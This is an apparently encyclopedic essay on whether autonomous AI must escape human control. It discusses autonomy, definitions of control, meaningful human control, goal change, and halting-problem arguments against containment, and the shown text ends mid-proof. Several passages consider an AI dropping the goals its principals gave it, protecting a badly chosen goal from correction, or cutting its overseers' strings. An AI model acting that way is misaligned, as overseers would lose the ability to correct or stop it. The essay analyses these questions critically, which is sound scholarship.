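# Would a sufficiently autonomous AI inevitably escape human control?

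## What do autonomy, control and inevitability mean in this debate?

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a machine with enough autonomy will eventually escape human control, whatever its makers do. Nyholm (2022) points out in *A new control problem?* that Alan Turing predicted something similar in 1951, four years before anyone coined the term "artificial intelligence". Academics, AI companies and governments now discuss the idea under the heading "loss of control". The claim is that escape is inevitable, so someone can reject it and still think escape is possible, or likely enough to justify expensive precautions. Some critics reply that a machine can be both autonomous and under control, and others that people never had control in the first place.

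In its plainest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will be autonomous.
2. What is autonomous is not under anyone else's control.
3. So people will lose control of sufficiently capable AI systems.

The conclusion follows if the words keep the same meaning from line to line, and much of the dispute is about whether they do. Engineers and philosophers use "autonomous" to mean different things, and much also depends on how strong a claim the word "will" expresses in the last line.

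### Turing and Wiener

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) argued that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect "the machines to take control" at some stage, a prospect that Samuel Butler had raised in his novel *Erewhon*. Turing based this conclusion on the machines' superior ability, without mentioning autonomy, and described their overtaking of people as "probable".

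*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) opens by disputing the assumption that people must remain in control of the machines they make, able to interfere or change policy at any time. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, published the article in *Science*. His counterexample was the checkers programs of the day, which learned from the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

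Wiener granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that this understanding might come too late. If a machine acts faster than its operators can take in what it is doing, their criticism comes after the damage, and an off switch is of little use to someone who does not know it is time to use it. He concluded that people who start a machine with which they "cannot efficiently interfere" should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Alignment is the current word for this match between what an AI system aims at and what the people responsible for it want.

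Wiener also makes a broader argument in the same article. Slave-owners want a slave to be useful, and therefore intelligent, but also subservient. Wiener thought these wishes contradicted each other: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. Engineers could in principle slow down a fast machine, but they could not avoid this problem as easily, because the intelligence that makes a machine useful also makes it less subservient.

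*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states the second premise more bluntly than either man did. It argues against full autonomy as a general goal for AI systems because it "entails the loss of the principal's control", the principal being the person or organisation for whom the system acts. Whether loss of control follows necessarily, as "entails" implies, depends on what full autonomy is.

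### Operational and full autonomy

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook popularized the definition of an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts in it to pursue goals. Engineers call an agent autonomous to the extent that it can do this without human guidance. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, observes that this usage takes the goal for granted. A self-driving car chooses when to brake and change lanes, but someone else gave it the goal of getting from one place to another safely and efficiently. To a philosopher, this looks like a weak kind of autonomy. The word's Greek roots mean "self" and "law", and for Kant autonomy was the capacity to give oneself the law, that is, to decide one's own goal or principle of action. Totschnig calls this stronger capacity full autonomy and argues that nobody can rule it out for a future AI, though he does not claim that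 anyone could build such a system today. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction, using the terms "weak" and "strong".

We can call the weaker capacity "operational autonomy", meaning the ability to carry out tasks without moment-to-moment human guidance, even if someone else set the goals.

A delivery drone can illustrate both autonomy and control. At its lowest setting, a dispatcher flies it by remote control. At the next, the drone plans its own route but waits for the dispatcher to confirm each take-off and each drop. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, calls this having a human in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot complete any task unless a person operates it or confirms the task. At the third setting, the drone makes the whole round by itself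 while the dispatcher watches a map and can call it back, which puts the human "on" the loop. At the highest setting, the human is out of the loop. The dispatcher enters an address and decides whether to send the drone, which then handles everything, including errors and unexpected events, until it returns.

Each of these settings is a degree of operational autonomy. Even at the highest setting, the drone doesn't decide whether parcels should be delivered. A drone with full autonomy could form its own view of the world, decide that delivering parcels wasn't worthwhile, and pursue a different goal. No setting on the dispatcher's dial gives it this ability, because the dial changes only how much the drone does unaided.

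Engineering papers often use "fully autonomous" for the highest level on a scale of autonomy, which makes it easy to miss how this sense differs from Kant's. In *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), the highest of five levels is a "fully autonomous system", but the user still specifies its task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* likewise grades systems by how far they rely on the principal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compiles such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but it cites work from 2025 for this, so the claim may be out of date. "Full autonomy entails loss of control" is therefore a different claim depending on which sense of autonomy the reader has in mind.

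Refusal is a poor test for telling the two capacities apart. *What is an intelligent system?* gives the example of a passenger who asks an autonomous car to ignore the traffic laws. The car refuses because its developer built respect for those laws into its permanent goals. Similarly, a drone may refuse to fly over an airport even when its dispatcher insists. The drone is following one person's instruction over another's, though its refusal looks wilful to the dispatcher.

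Full autonomy is probably also a matter of degree. Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy*, in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's analysis, in which an entity is more autonomous the more its past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arose within it rather than from outside design, and the better it can reflect on and modify them. Wheeler thinks that ranking high on these three dimensions is still not quite enough for the machine of the disaster scenarios, which would also need to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of evidence.

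If "autonomous" means operational autonomy, the first premise of the numbered argument is a forecast about what people will choose to build. It is a fairly safe forecast, because systems that work unattended save labour. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers mean an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes it from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent with a web browser, a bank account and a duty to ask before every step has more agency and less autonomy than one that can only use a calculator but never has to ask. *Defining AI Agents* reports a 2025 argument that designers can set autonomy independently of capability, so great ability does not by itself make a system operationally autonomous. The second premise looks doubtful on this reading, since the dispatcher with the map and the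 recall button seems to have a good deal of control over a drone that is flying itself.

Suppose instead that "autonomous" means fully autonomous. The second premise then looks much stronger, because the dispatcher's control is at best conditional if the drone can abandon the dispatcher's goals at any time. But the first premise is no longer obvious, since capable systems may not be autonomous in that sense. The argument is most persuasive when a reader accepts the first premise thinking of the drone's limited autonomy and the second thinking of full autonomy in Kant's sense. The conclusion then doesn't follow, because the two premises are about different kinds of autonomy.

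### What control requires

Causing something is different from controlling it. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, a lecture at Amherst College, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) illustrates the difference with ballistic trajectories and remote control. Someone who fires a bullet causes its whole flight but cannot change its course once it has left the barrel. The operator of a guided missile has control because they can see when it drifts and correct it.

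Wiener had reached the same conclusion from medicine. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he receives no signals about his body's position. Wiener's example from business is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner can stop the line any day, but he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it.

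Control is the ability to bring something reliably into the states one wants, using information about what it is doing. It does not require control over every cause. Wheeler, following Dennett, mentions a footballer who cannot control the wind but can still bend a free kick through it by allowing for it. On this definition, having designed and trained an AI system does not show that people control it. They may be in the position of a marksman, who aims a bullet but cannot steer it after firing.

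Nyholm adds several distinctions. Control can be more or less direct: a driver turns the wheel, while a passenger with an obliging chauffeur says "left here". It can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in bad weather and when tired, whereas a novice has only a fragile control that lasts as long as conditions are good. (A system that behaves in the laboratory and nowhere else is under fragile control of this sort.) And control has at least five dimensions, which can vary separately:

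- whether the thing tracks one's values, wishes or instructions;
- how well one understands it;
- whether one can monitor it;
- whether one can intervene, and how precisely, how often and how easily;
- whether one can change it, update it or stop it.

A person who had all of these dimensions in full, in every circumstance, would have maximal control. Nyholm, who asks whether such control would always be good, thinks that each dimension is usually only partly present and that the parts of control are spread across several people.

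The drone at its highest setting fits that description. It tracks its instructions well, but nobody can monitor or steer it during its forty minutes in the air. The dispatcher is then in the marksman's position, and the drone does all the sensing and correcting itself. The engineers understand its route planner much better than the neural network that recognises washing lines. The fleet manager can ground every drone tomorrow morning and have the software changed. A single yes or no can't describe whether the drone is "under control", because there are at least five separate measures of control, divided among three parties.

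This affects the second premise too. If "not under anyone else's control" means "not under anyone's maximal control", the premise is true but uninteresting, because nobody has maximal control of a lorry or an employee either. The premise is alarming only if it means that nobody else keeps enough control to matter, and that claim needs an argument.

### Control of the machine and control of one's affairs

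A newer proposal starts from the person who is supposed to be in control, rather than the thing being controlled. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise the literature on losing control for seldom defining control. They define it as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then to attain them reliably. This excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals reached by luck, such as winning the lottery without cheating.

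They give four conditions for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them when they fail. There must be a working control loop that senses the situation, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again. The means of control must have what cyberneticians call requisite variety, meaning roughly that they can respond to the range of disturbances they will face. A heater that keeps a house warm in autumn but not in a blizzard lacks it. Finally, if any parts of the means have their own goals, those goals must align well enough with the goals of the whole.

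Their main example is a delivery company with drivers. The company gets parcels delivered by setting routes, schedules and bonuses. It does not decide how a driver takes a corner or lifts a parcel out of the van, and it doesn't need to. The company can control its deliveries without controlling the driver's steering because control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Chin and colleagues also express this as a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of g if some s within its reach makes f(g, s) = yes. Being in control of one goal does not imply being in control of another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other.

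None of the four conditions can hold perfectly. A loop may fail, no system can respond to every disturbance, and delegating work gives others some power. Chin and colleagues conclude that no one has "absolute control", and they treat control as a matter of degree.

Under this definition, a population that had reduced its ambitions to whatever its machines allowed might still seem fully in control, because what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. Chin and colleagues address part of this problem by treating the loss of the ability to set goals in some domain as itself a loss of control. They leave to judgement how far a person can reduce their ambitions before that counts as a loss.

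The definition separates two things that people often confuse. One is losing control of AI systems, so that nobody can direct, correct or stop them any longer. The other is losing control of what people care about, such as food, courts that can find out the truth, or a say in how they live. Most definitions in the literature describe the first. Chin and colleagues remark that writers often assume the first leads to the second, and that it is not always clear how it would.

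Losing control of a machine and losing something people care about can each happen without the other. A delivery drone that ignores its recall signal and flies out to sea is beyond anyone's control, but little is lost besides its parcel. Conversely, Chin and colleagues describe courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with AI-generated fake submissions. The systems may be doing exactly what their users ask, yet the courts become less able to do their job, even though no machine has taken control of them. Chin and colleagues add that this kind of loss doesn't require anything close to superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and that milder forms of it have existed for a long time.

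The numbered argument concludes only that people will lose control of AI systems. To reach the outcome people fear, it needs the further premise that those who lose control of such systems will also lose control of what they care about. That premise is easy to believe of a superintelligence with its own aims, which could presumably counter whatever people tried, but it is false of a runaway drone.

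### Three ways of being inevitable

"Inevitable" means certain to happen, not just likely. Some chance every year that control will fail for good does not by itself make failure inevitable, though people often argue that control must therefore fail "sooner or later". If pₙ is the chance of failure in year n, given that control has lasted until then, the chance that control survives N years is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). With a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, that product is about 0.37 after a century and shrinks towards zero. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance that control ever fails stays below 2 per cent. In general, as long as no single year brings certain failure, eventual failure is certain only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. The "sooner or later" argument therefore depends on the unstated assumption that people will not reduce the risk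 fast enough to keep that sum finite.

An outcome can also be certain in different ways, and each of them calls for different evidence.

Loss of control may be certain as a matter of logic. People who say that autonomy entails loss of control are making this claim, and Wiener's word "self-contradictory" suggests it too. The claim needs a proof or an analysis of the concepts, and experiments have no bearing on it. One coherent description of a system that is both autonomous and under control would refute it, even if nobody ever built the system.

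"Inevitable" may mean that escape is certain given the facts about such systems. In this sense, any sufficiently capable machine will get beyond correction because of how goals, learning or differences in ability work, even though one can describe a machine that does not. Wiener's argument from speed has this form, and one could check its premises by measuring how fast the machine acts and how long people need to understand what it has done. Supporting a claim of this kind requires a mechanism that covers every system people could build, and evidence that real systems behave as the mechanism predicts. Observations alone can't settle the question, because one escape shows only that escape is possible, and even a thousand obedient systems of modest ability show little about very able ones.

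Or escape may be certain given how people will behave. Even if controllable systems are possible, people might still build uncontrollable ones, or give up control, because a competitor is doing so or because supervision is dull and costs money. The evidence for this comes from economics, politics and the history of technology. Certainty is hardest to reach here, because the people whose behavior is being forecast can read the forecast and act on it. Wiener evidently hoped they would, since he ends his article by urging scientists to imagine where the new powers may lead before rushing to use them.

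## Does being autonomous rule out being controlled by someone else?

A delivery drone seems to be both autonomous and under someone else's control. It plans its own route and adjusts to the wind without help, but turns around when the dispatcher presses the recall button. If that description is coherent, it refutes the claim that autonomy logically guarantees escape.

People who find the argument convincing tend to answer that such a drone isn't really autonomous. This answer switches from operational autonomy to full autonomy, and the premise that capable AI systems will be fully autonomous needs its own defence. One could repair the argument by adding that machines good enough at working unattended will also start to choose their own ends. But that is a claim about how intelligence works. It doesn't follow from the meaning of "autonomous", since a machine might be superb at finding means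 and have no say in its ends.

An article on AIhub calls it a category mistake to treat these two capacities as the same, and adds that no current AI system has the stronger one. Confusing them also creates a practical problem, because a company that blames an accident on its system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who chose its training, its permissions and where to deploy it.

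### Dennett's drone

In *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience*, Dennett described to Cashin-Garbutt (2019) a thought experiment in which a machine gradually becomes autonomous. It starts with a military drone that a human operator flies remotely. The task is to move the operator's powers of control and decision into the drone until someone can "cut the puppet strings" and leave it to fly itself. Dennett wanted to explain consciousness without an inner witness watching a screen and pressing buttons, but the exercise is just as useful for working out what happens to the drone's owner.

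At first, the drone's owner flies it herself. The drone can move in several independent ways, which engineers call degrees of freedom, and Dennett told Tufts Now (2020) that each of these is an opportunity for control. The owner controls all of them, so she can make the drone do anything it is physically able to do, as long as the radio link holds and she can keep up.

Bortolotti (2019), in *growing autonomy 2*, summarises a talk in which Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish named the later stages. The Recogniser drone carries sensors, detectors for features of its surroundings, and controllers whose outputs compete to move it. Engineers tune it, send it out and review how it did. Its architecture doesn't change, so it cannot learn to recognise a new kind of thing. The owner has stopped steering, but she knows roughly what the drone can recognise and how it will respond, and between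 flights she can retune it. (Only roughly, because some of its reasons for responding as it does will have evolved, with no engineer having designed them.)

The Regulator drone can generate new detectors and controllers, and it has a monitor that checks its responses. This step probably weakens the owner's control more than any other, because what she knows about the drone's abilities goes out of date as it learns, and a good test flight is weaker evidence of how it will fly the next day. She can still decide where it trains, stop it learning, go back to an earlier version, or ground it.

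The next drone, the Reporter, is more complex again and, judging by its name, can tell others something about what it is doing. In the interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Dennett explains that agents came to monitor and reflect on their own behaviour because they had to give and take advice, and that responsible adults, unlike small children or animals, can be moved by other people's reasons. A drone that can take advice gives the owner a new way to influence it, but only if its reports are accurate and it finds her reasons good.

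The last stage, the Ruminator, represents to itself its own picture of the world and information about its own reactions. Dennett says human beings can remember how good an idea seemed at the time, evaluate that evaluation, and change their policies. A drone that could do this might drop the policy its owner gave it. She could argue with it or still lock the hangar, but she couldn't assume it was following the instructions she left.

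None of these steps removes the recall button. Each one adds a new control on board, and removing the owner's control is a separate decision, which is why Dennett has to mention cutting the strings. The owner could leave the strings attached to the Ruminator. It might then try to cut them or persuade her not to use them, but whether it would depends on its goals and abilities.

One can define autonomy so that it excludes any control by others. Dennett comes close to this in his lecture, where he describes autonomy as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself. Keeping that ability means preventing others from taking control, which requires keeping one's thinking private. A drone whose owner could read its thoughts would not have secure autonomy in this sense. If "autonomous" means "controlled by nobody else", then by definition nobody else controls an autonomous machine. But claiming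 that capable AI systems will be autonomous then means predicting that their owners will give up or lose every means of controlling them, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

### Control exercised in advance

An owner who cannot reach her drone in flight can still restrict where, when and for what purpose she sends it. She can, for example, give it no weapon and only enough fuel for forty minutes. If she reviews each flight and changes the limits for the next, she has a slow control loop, like a marksman who sees where the first bullet lands and adjusts the sights before firing again. This gives her control over the series of flights, but only if she can survive the worst of them.

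Writers on autonomous weapons have worked out this sort of control in the most detail. The principle that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force became popular with campaigners and officials before anybody had said exactly what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a disagreement about when people must exercise that control. Roorda thinks it is enough to follow NATO's targeting procedures, planning an attack properly beforehand and choosing suitable means. Others insist that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

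Having a person present may add very little human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on. She helps cause the attack, but she lacks the information and options she would need to control it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the related point that a human supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

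Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore start with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, a person has "guidance control" over an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go out and help a stranger in the street and still be unable to do it, so the process that keeps him indoors does not respond to reasons well enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

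Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if there were children at the target. A system tracks that reason if it would hold its fire whenever children were there, across a wide enough range of circumstances. It isn't enough that no children happened to be there today. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake, but had learned to look for snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

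Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can properly answer for what it does. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is still responsible because he decided to drink. Aircraft are a more complicated case. Collision-avoidance systems steer airliners away from each other, and pilots can override them but normally defer to them in split-second emergencies. The pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers have a duty not to make that check impossible.

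Neither condition limits how much a system may do unaided. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people can and should combine higher levels of autonomy with human control, so they deny that operational autonomy excludes control. Their idea of control is unusual, though. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineers traditionally look for a causal relation between controller and system, whereas tracking concerns how well the system's behaviour matches its controllers' reasons and changes with them. A regent who always did what a child king had reason to want would track the king's reasons very well, but nobody would say that the child controlled him. Tracking seems to need some means of correction as well before it amounts to control in the sense used here. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system could be under meaningful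 human control and still pursue bad goals, and that people may disagree about whose reasons count.

Full autonomy would also make tracking precarious. A machine that followed its commander's reasons only because they matched its own goals might stop as soon as those goals changed.

### Could a machine replace the ends it was given?

Totschnig thinks a general AI may very well do so, which would supply the premise that the argument from meaning lacks. He argues against what he calls the finality argument, which he finds in Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stephen Omohundro and others. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every option by how well it serves the agent's final goal. Giving up that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so a rational agent never does, and full autonomy is impossible for it. Bostrom's example is an AI that has the goal of making paper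 clips, becomes superintelligent, and turns the whole universe into paper clips without ever reconsidering its goal.

People sometimes change their goals, as when someone drops a political cause after many years to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left humans with a muddle of competing drives, so she never had a truly final goal, whereas engineers can build a machine that has one. Totschnig grants that this reply has some force. His main objection is to the finality argument's premise that what an agent wants is wholly separate from what it believes. He thinks this premise is wrong in two ways.

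One argument is that an AI that learns far more than its makers could come to read its goal in ways they never imagined, even if the wording stayed the same. Totschnig discusses a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen about whether something with the right shape is still a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. An AI that decided it wasn't would have no reason to convert the universe into paper clips. Petersen suspected that a precise technical specification might avoid the problem. Totschnig doubts it, because technical terms rest on scientific theories, which can turn out to be false. People who received an old instruction to do something with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, would have to decide whether to read it as its writers did or as they would have if they had known that phlogiston doesn't exist.

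The other objection is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the individual will. Totschnig argues that on each of these views, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in that source.

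Totschnig's point about meaning is persuasive, and it counts against any plan to write down a goal once and leave the machine to pursue it. He also says that reinterpreting a goal amounts, for practical purposes, to full autonomy. But an official who reads an old statute in a surprising way hasn't chosen her own ends, and a court that can correct her can keep her reading from drifting very far.

Totschnig's point about validity, which he considers incontrovertible, is more doubtful. A machine might know that people expect goals to have a justification and still pursue its own goal without one. It could understand human values very well without being moved by them, just as an anthropologist can record taboos without adopting them. Defenders of the finality argument can also say that if an AI drops a goal because the goal fails to serve some value, then serving that value was its final goal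 all along, and nothing has yet shown that the AI would give up that value. Totschnig would presumably answer that a mind can come to recognise a value simply by understanding the world better. Philosophers have debated whether beliefs alone can move anyone in this way since at least Hume's time, and they haven't settled the question even for people.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against attributing human quirks to machines, while Totschnig complains that they model future minds on present-day programs. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's paper, suspects that everyone in the discussion assumes people ought to project some image of themselves onto future AI and disagrees only about which one. Totschnig's evidence about existing machines is also out of date. He attributed their fixed goals to their narrow knowledge, giving the example of a self-driving car that can learn only about traffic.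 Language models have since learned something about nearly every subject people write about, including moral philosophy.

Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paper-clip AI is unfounded, and that so is the hope of keeping a human-level or superhuman AI under control. Even if his argument is right, both conclusions seem too strong. If nobody can predict how such a machine would come to see the world, it might adopt a monstrous goal, or it might decide to go on serving people. His argument does support the claim that a good goal at the start doesn't guarantee good behavior later. The finality argument isn't reassuring either, because an agent that protects its goal will protect a badly chosen one from the people trying to correct it.

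### Would a truly autonomous machine have to be ethical?

There is a much more cheerful view of self-governing machines. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that people fear autonomous machines because they confuse autonomy with independence, meaning mere freedom from outside constraint. They follow Kant in thinking that autonomy requires reasons, and they argue as follows:

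1. An action is autonomous when the agent's own reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The opening premise is close to a definition. Hooker and Kim say that an action has two explanations, one in terms of causes (neurons, circuits) and one in terms of reasons. A hiccup has only causes, whereas someone who holds their breath to stop the hiccups also has a reason, which is that they had heard it might work. The premise about coherence is fairly modest, because the reasons needn't be good, only coherent enough to explain what the agent did.

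The argument depends mostly on the premise that ethical principles are conditions of coherence. Hooker and Kim defend it by saying that if a reason justifies an action for one agent, it justifies the same action for anyone to whom the reason applies. Take someone who lies because deceiving people is convenient. By acting on that reason, he adopts a policy of lying for everyone who finds it convenient. But if everyone followed the policy, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer serve his purpose, so his reasoning defeats itself. The test allows some lies. The employees who told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was could have wanted everyone with the same reason to lie too, because the lie would have kept the secret even if the police hadn't believed it.

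A confidence trickster poses a problem for this view. His reasons seem to explain his conduct very well: he lies because it pays, and it pays because most people tell the truth. He can even agree that anyone in his position would be equally justified in lying. Hooker and Kim say that his reasons are inconsistent with the assumption that everyone who shares them acts on them. But he knows that assumption is false, and they need to show why his reasons must be consistent with it. Their view also oddly implies that unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency. If the trickster is not acting as an agent when he swindles people, it is hard to say what anyone could blame him for. Henry Sidgwick raised much the same problem for Kant in the nineteenth century.

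Even if the argument succeeds, it would show that the machine behaves ethically, which is different from being under human control. Hooker and Kim derive a duty to respect the autonomy of other agents, and say it ensures that autonomous machines will not take over "in unethical ways". They also hold that coercion does not violate anyone's autonomy if it prevents only unethical behaviour. Their robot companion may grab its owner's arm when he tries to steal a phone, but it may not lock him in a closet to stop him cheating on his taxes, because that would also prevent him from doing innocent things. The owner of such a machine might be quite safe, but he couldn't rely on it to obey him.

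A capable machine would not have to be autonomous in this demanding sense. Hooker and Kim say that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it, and that an autonomous robot must also produce reasons that somebody can test. They give the example of an ambulance that uses its siren to save time when there is no emergency. This reason fails the test because other drivers would ignore sirens if all ambulances did the same. A designer could hide the problem by splitting the policy into many narrow rules, each for one route and one hour of the day, so the test works only on the real, fully general reason. That reason may be very hard to find when a neural network makes the choice. Hooker and Kim admit that a truly autonomous machine would be extremely difficult to build, and that merely independent machines can ignore any code of ethics programmed into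 them. They are recommending what to build, so their argument gives little reassurance about a capable machine built in another way.

### Does choosing an agent's values amount to controlling it?

A developer might claim to control a machine without needing to give it orders or recall it, because she decided what it would want. Whatever it does of its own accord, she would say, is what she wanted it to do. Philosophers of free will have invented very similar cases about people.

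In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. In the first, neuroscientists produce Plum's thoughts moment by moment with something like a radio transmitter. In the second, they program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly and then leave him alone. In the third, his family and community train him to reason that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum is not morally responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible in a later one.

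In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Using her knowledge of the complete state of the world and its deterministic laws, she assembles a zygote that will grow into a man named Ernie. He will deliberate rationally, with full self-control, and do what brings the event about.

Pereboom and Mele ask about responsibility, but we can also ask about control in the same cases. The neuroscientists with the transmitter plainly control Plum, just as an operator controls a drone by radio. Those who program him and then leave have caused his character but can no longer correct it. Diana is harder to classify because she never intervenes again, yet her foresight lets her reliably get what she wants without doing so.

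If Ernie is autonomous and Diana controls what he does, then an autonomous agent can be under someone else's control. If he isn't autonomous because she chose his values, then an AI whose developers had successfully chosen its values wouldn't be autonomous either. The argument from meaning holds only if Ernie is autonomous and Diana does not control him. That is a strange claim about Diana but a fair one about real developers, who choose a machine's training without being able to deduce what it will do next week, let alone in thirty years. They may have great influence over its values, but they still need some way to correct it if they got those values wrong.

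Asking whose goal an agent serves does not always settle whether someone else controls it. Ratnam's essay *Autonomy, Freedom and Control*, which builds on Dennett's lecture, suggests that something else controls a person if it systematically shapes their actions towards a goal that is not their own. This test works well for a hostage with a gun to his head, who can choose his actions but will probably choose the ones his captor wants. It gives no clear answer about Ernie, because Diana made her goal his. Fischer and Ravizza, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report, require that the process behind an action be the agent's own, which excludes brainwashing and indoctrination. This requires, in part, that the agent has taken responsibility for the way it makes decisions, but a designer could presumably build an AI that was disposed to do that too.

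### Machines with no ends of their own

Some critics think this concedes too much, because machines don't have ends of their own and never will. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, maintains that AI systems only pursue objectives that people give them and so lack the autonomy that stories of a takeover require. A New Hampshire Public Radio commentary (2017) likewise describes computers as tools and says that "their intentions are our intentions." Dennett told Cashin-Garbutt something similar about deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He said that such systems are parasitic on human understanding and don't set their own goals. But he attributed this to their architecture, and his drone example shows that he did not regard autonomous machines as impossible.

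Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think the relevant kind of machine is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form that a computer could run. They conclude that no computer could ever equal human intelligence or have a will of its own. The weak point is the assumption that a machine must reproduce the workings of the brain to match what brains achieve. The checkers program Wiener described beat its programmer without modelling his nervous system. A defender can rightly answer that checkers is a narrow game with exact rules and that the rest of life isn't, but this leaves open how much of the rest a machine could manage by other means.

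If these critics are right about ends, machines will never be fully autonomous, so the meaning of "autonomous" can't show that they will escape control. But a machine can be harmful and hard to stop without choosing its own ends. Hooker and Kim imagine a caregiver robot that puts its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. The robot didn't choose the goal of making dinner, but it found a means that nobody had thought to forbid, and somebody would have to notice and reach the switch in time to save the cat. Many people would still feel safer if machines could never be fully autonomous, because of what Wheeler describes as a "guiding intuition" that the dangers in the disaster scenarios arise only once a machine is a fully autonomous agent.

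Programs much simpler than an autonomous AI have escaped their creators' control. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between machines on the early internet. It spread much faster than he had intended, and he had no way to recall it. Nobody thought the program had a will or had chosen its own goals, yet administrators had to remove it from thousands of computers.

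## Do mathematics and computer science show that control is impossible?

Several writers claim to have proved that nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI. If one of these proofs worked, it would hold whatever the AI's goals were, even if it had none. Most of the claimed proofs start from cybernetics or from computability theory, which studies the questions that a computer program can answer. The theorems they rely on are sound, but the steps from those theorems to conclusions about AI are much weaker.

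### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Running a program can show that it stops, but one that is still running after a week might stop tomorrow or never. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that, given any program and its input, always determines in finite time whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

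Suppose somebody had written a program, called Halts, that could always determine whether a given program would eventually stop on a given input. We could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Halts predicts that the program would stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it would loop. If we give Contrary its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts. Halts is then wrong, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem "undecidable" when no procedure can answer every case correctly in a finite time.

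In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use this result to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. They grant that people can define harm precisely. People would then need a checker, Harm(R, D), which takes a program R and data D about the state of the world and returns whether running R on D will harm humans. A controller would run R only if the answer was no.

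The proof that the checker cannot exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then carries out a harmful operation. If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches that operation, so it harms people exactly when T stops. Anyone with the checker could therefore solve the halting problem by checking whether HaltHarm is harmful. The halting problem is unsolvable, so the checker cannot exist.

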